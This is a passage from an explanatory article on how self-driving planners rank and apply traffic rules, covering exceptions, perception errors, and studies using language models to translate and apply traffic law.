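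Engineers can also derive rules, or parts of them, from data. At Waterloo, an algorithm built the rules from labelled scenes. Censi and colleagues suggest learning thresholds, such as the clearance to leave around an obstacle, from the way people drive locally. If the learned clearance were too large for a narrow street, the car in their example would still get through because avoiding a blockage ranks above keeping clearance, whereas Apollo had no such rule above its safety margin.

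Abandoning written rules does not solve the problem. Koopman points out that retraining a learned planner on a situation it handled badly does not always correct its behaviour. A written exception at least applies whenever its conditions hold.

A hybrid planner can reduce the number of rules people have to write. A learned model proposes paths, and the planner chooses among them using a short ranking of priorities. Engineers have to write that ranking, but they do not have to describe every manoeuvre. Combinations of learned and rule-based planners have also done better in rare simulated scenes than either kind alone.

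Such a ranking still needs a planner that looks far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. At each moment, the car obeys all the rules that apply within its short planning horizon. By the time the sign comes within that horizon, the car has no room to finish overtaking or drop back, so it has to break the rule. The paper combines a ranked rulebook with a planner trained by trial and error, so that the car returns to its lane in time.

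### What if the car misreads the scene?

Kothawade and colleagues write that their system will always decide correctly if its rules and its description of the scene are correct. The second condition is hard to meet. Waymo changed the priority of construction zones in June 2026, but its taxis still drove into closed lanes that autumn, possibly because they had not recognised that the lanes were closed.

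A good ranking can make a perception error more dangerous. In the obstacle example, getting around a blockage should outrank lane keeping so that the car can pass a parked van. But if the system mistakes the last car in a queue at a red light for a parked one, the car will follow the same ranking and pull into the oncoming lane. If lane keeping ranked higher, the car would correctly wait.

Defeasible rules give some protection against this, because an exception applies only when the car has established that its conditions are met. If the car is unsure whether it can see all approaching traffic, rule 140 keeps it from overtaking. But this works only if the general rule is the cautious one. On an ordinary road the general rule is to keep driving, and stopping for a school bus is the exception. A car that fails to recognise the bus follows the general rule and drives past.

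Engineers could require different amounts of evidence for different exceptions. A car might stop if there is a 10% chance that the vehicle ahead is a school bus with its lights flashing, but cross a solid line to pass a van only if it is 99% certain that the van is parked and the other lane is clear. The planner would need probabilities instead of yes-or-no facts. Morignot and Nashashibi said that a drawback of their own system was that it could not express uncertainty.

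Cars may also recognise an object but not what the law requires them to do. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) monitored 20 self-driving systems from research institutions at a competition in China, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians on crosswalks, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. The researchers had designed the 15 test scenes to provoke violations, so these rates don't represent everyday driving. They suspect that many of the systems treat other road users as objects to avoid, without representing who has priority.

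### Can a language model find the rule that applies?

Language models could do much of the work of turning law into code, and they are trained on far more traffic law than any engineer has read. But so far they make many mistakes. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that a system based on GPT-4 translated traffic rules into formal logic with about 73% accuracy. Newer models may do better, but even a small error rate matters when a traffic code has hundreds of rules.

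Jian and colleagues tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-8B, could work out when a rule applies. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and drew up 227 labels for features of a scene, such as "T-intersection". For each provision, the model had to pick the labels that the text required. The researchers compared several ways of helping it:

| Method | Chosen labels that were right | Right labels that it found |
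|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 19% | 96% |
| Model with further training on the provisions | 87% | 39% |
| Model that looks up passages in a reference document | 40% | 93% |
| Model with a trained prompt for each label | 76% | 95% |

On its own, the model chose labels based on what usually occurs together. For example, it often added "intersection" to a provision that mentioned traffic lights, even when the law didn't mention an intersection. After further training, it chose so few labels that it missed most of the right ones. The fourth method, developed by Jian and colleagues, was the best overall, but about a quarter of its labels were still wrong.

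The system retrieves a provision only if the scene has every feature on the provision's list. If the list includes a feature that the law does not require, the car will sometimes ignore a rule that applies. If the list omits a feature that the law does require, the car will follow the rule where it does not apply, which can lead it to act too literally.

Other researchers use language models during training. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to copy expert driving in the CARLA simulator. They then rewarded it for passing three hand-written checks, based on the UK Highway Code, for safe speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. A second model extracted the facts the checks needed from each image, such as a wet road or a person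 waiting to cross. The share of checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, and the best version never failed the check on giving way.

That reduces the failures by about two thirds, but the test could miss failures because the same model supplied the facts in both training and evaluation. If it overlooked a pedestrian, the check on giving way did not apply, so the car could not fail it. The evaluation also scored single actions on recorded scenes, without the car actually driving.

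The reward has no ranking either. Each rule that applies counts +1 if the action obeys it and −1 if not, and the formula takes the average and adds a small bonus for each rule obeyed. An action that keeps to a safe speed and distance but fails to give way to a pedestrian scores

(1 + 1 − 1) / 3 + 0.05 × 2/3 ≈ 0.37

before a penalty for differing from the expert. An action that gives way but is slightly too fast scores exactly the same. Dagda and colleagues could correct this by ranking the three rules, as a rulebook does.

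Giving a language model the right facts may not be enough to make it obey a rule. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) added a separate traffic-light detector to LMDrive, a driving system based on a language model. Red-light violations fell by only 13%. *DriveQA* (2025), which tests models on questions like those in a driving exam, found that models without special training struggled to apply traffic rules at intersections, but training on such questions helped considerably.

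Most of this work is about finding and obeying rules, and less of it deals with when to depart from them. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) comes closer to addressing exceptions. It uses a language model to revise a rule that conflicts with the outcome of a simulation, for example one that classifies safe driving as unsafe. The method scores each revision partly on how well the new rule matches the results and how little it changes the original. This could help engineers find a missing exception, but only after a simulation has included the situation that calls for it.

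Jian and colleagues leave justified departures from the law to future work. Their system would correctly determine that a car behind the delivery van must not cross the solid line, so the car would keep waiting.
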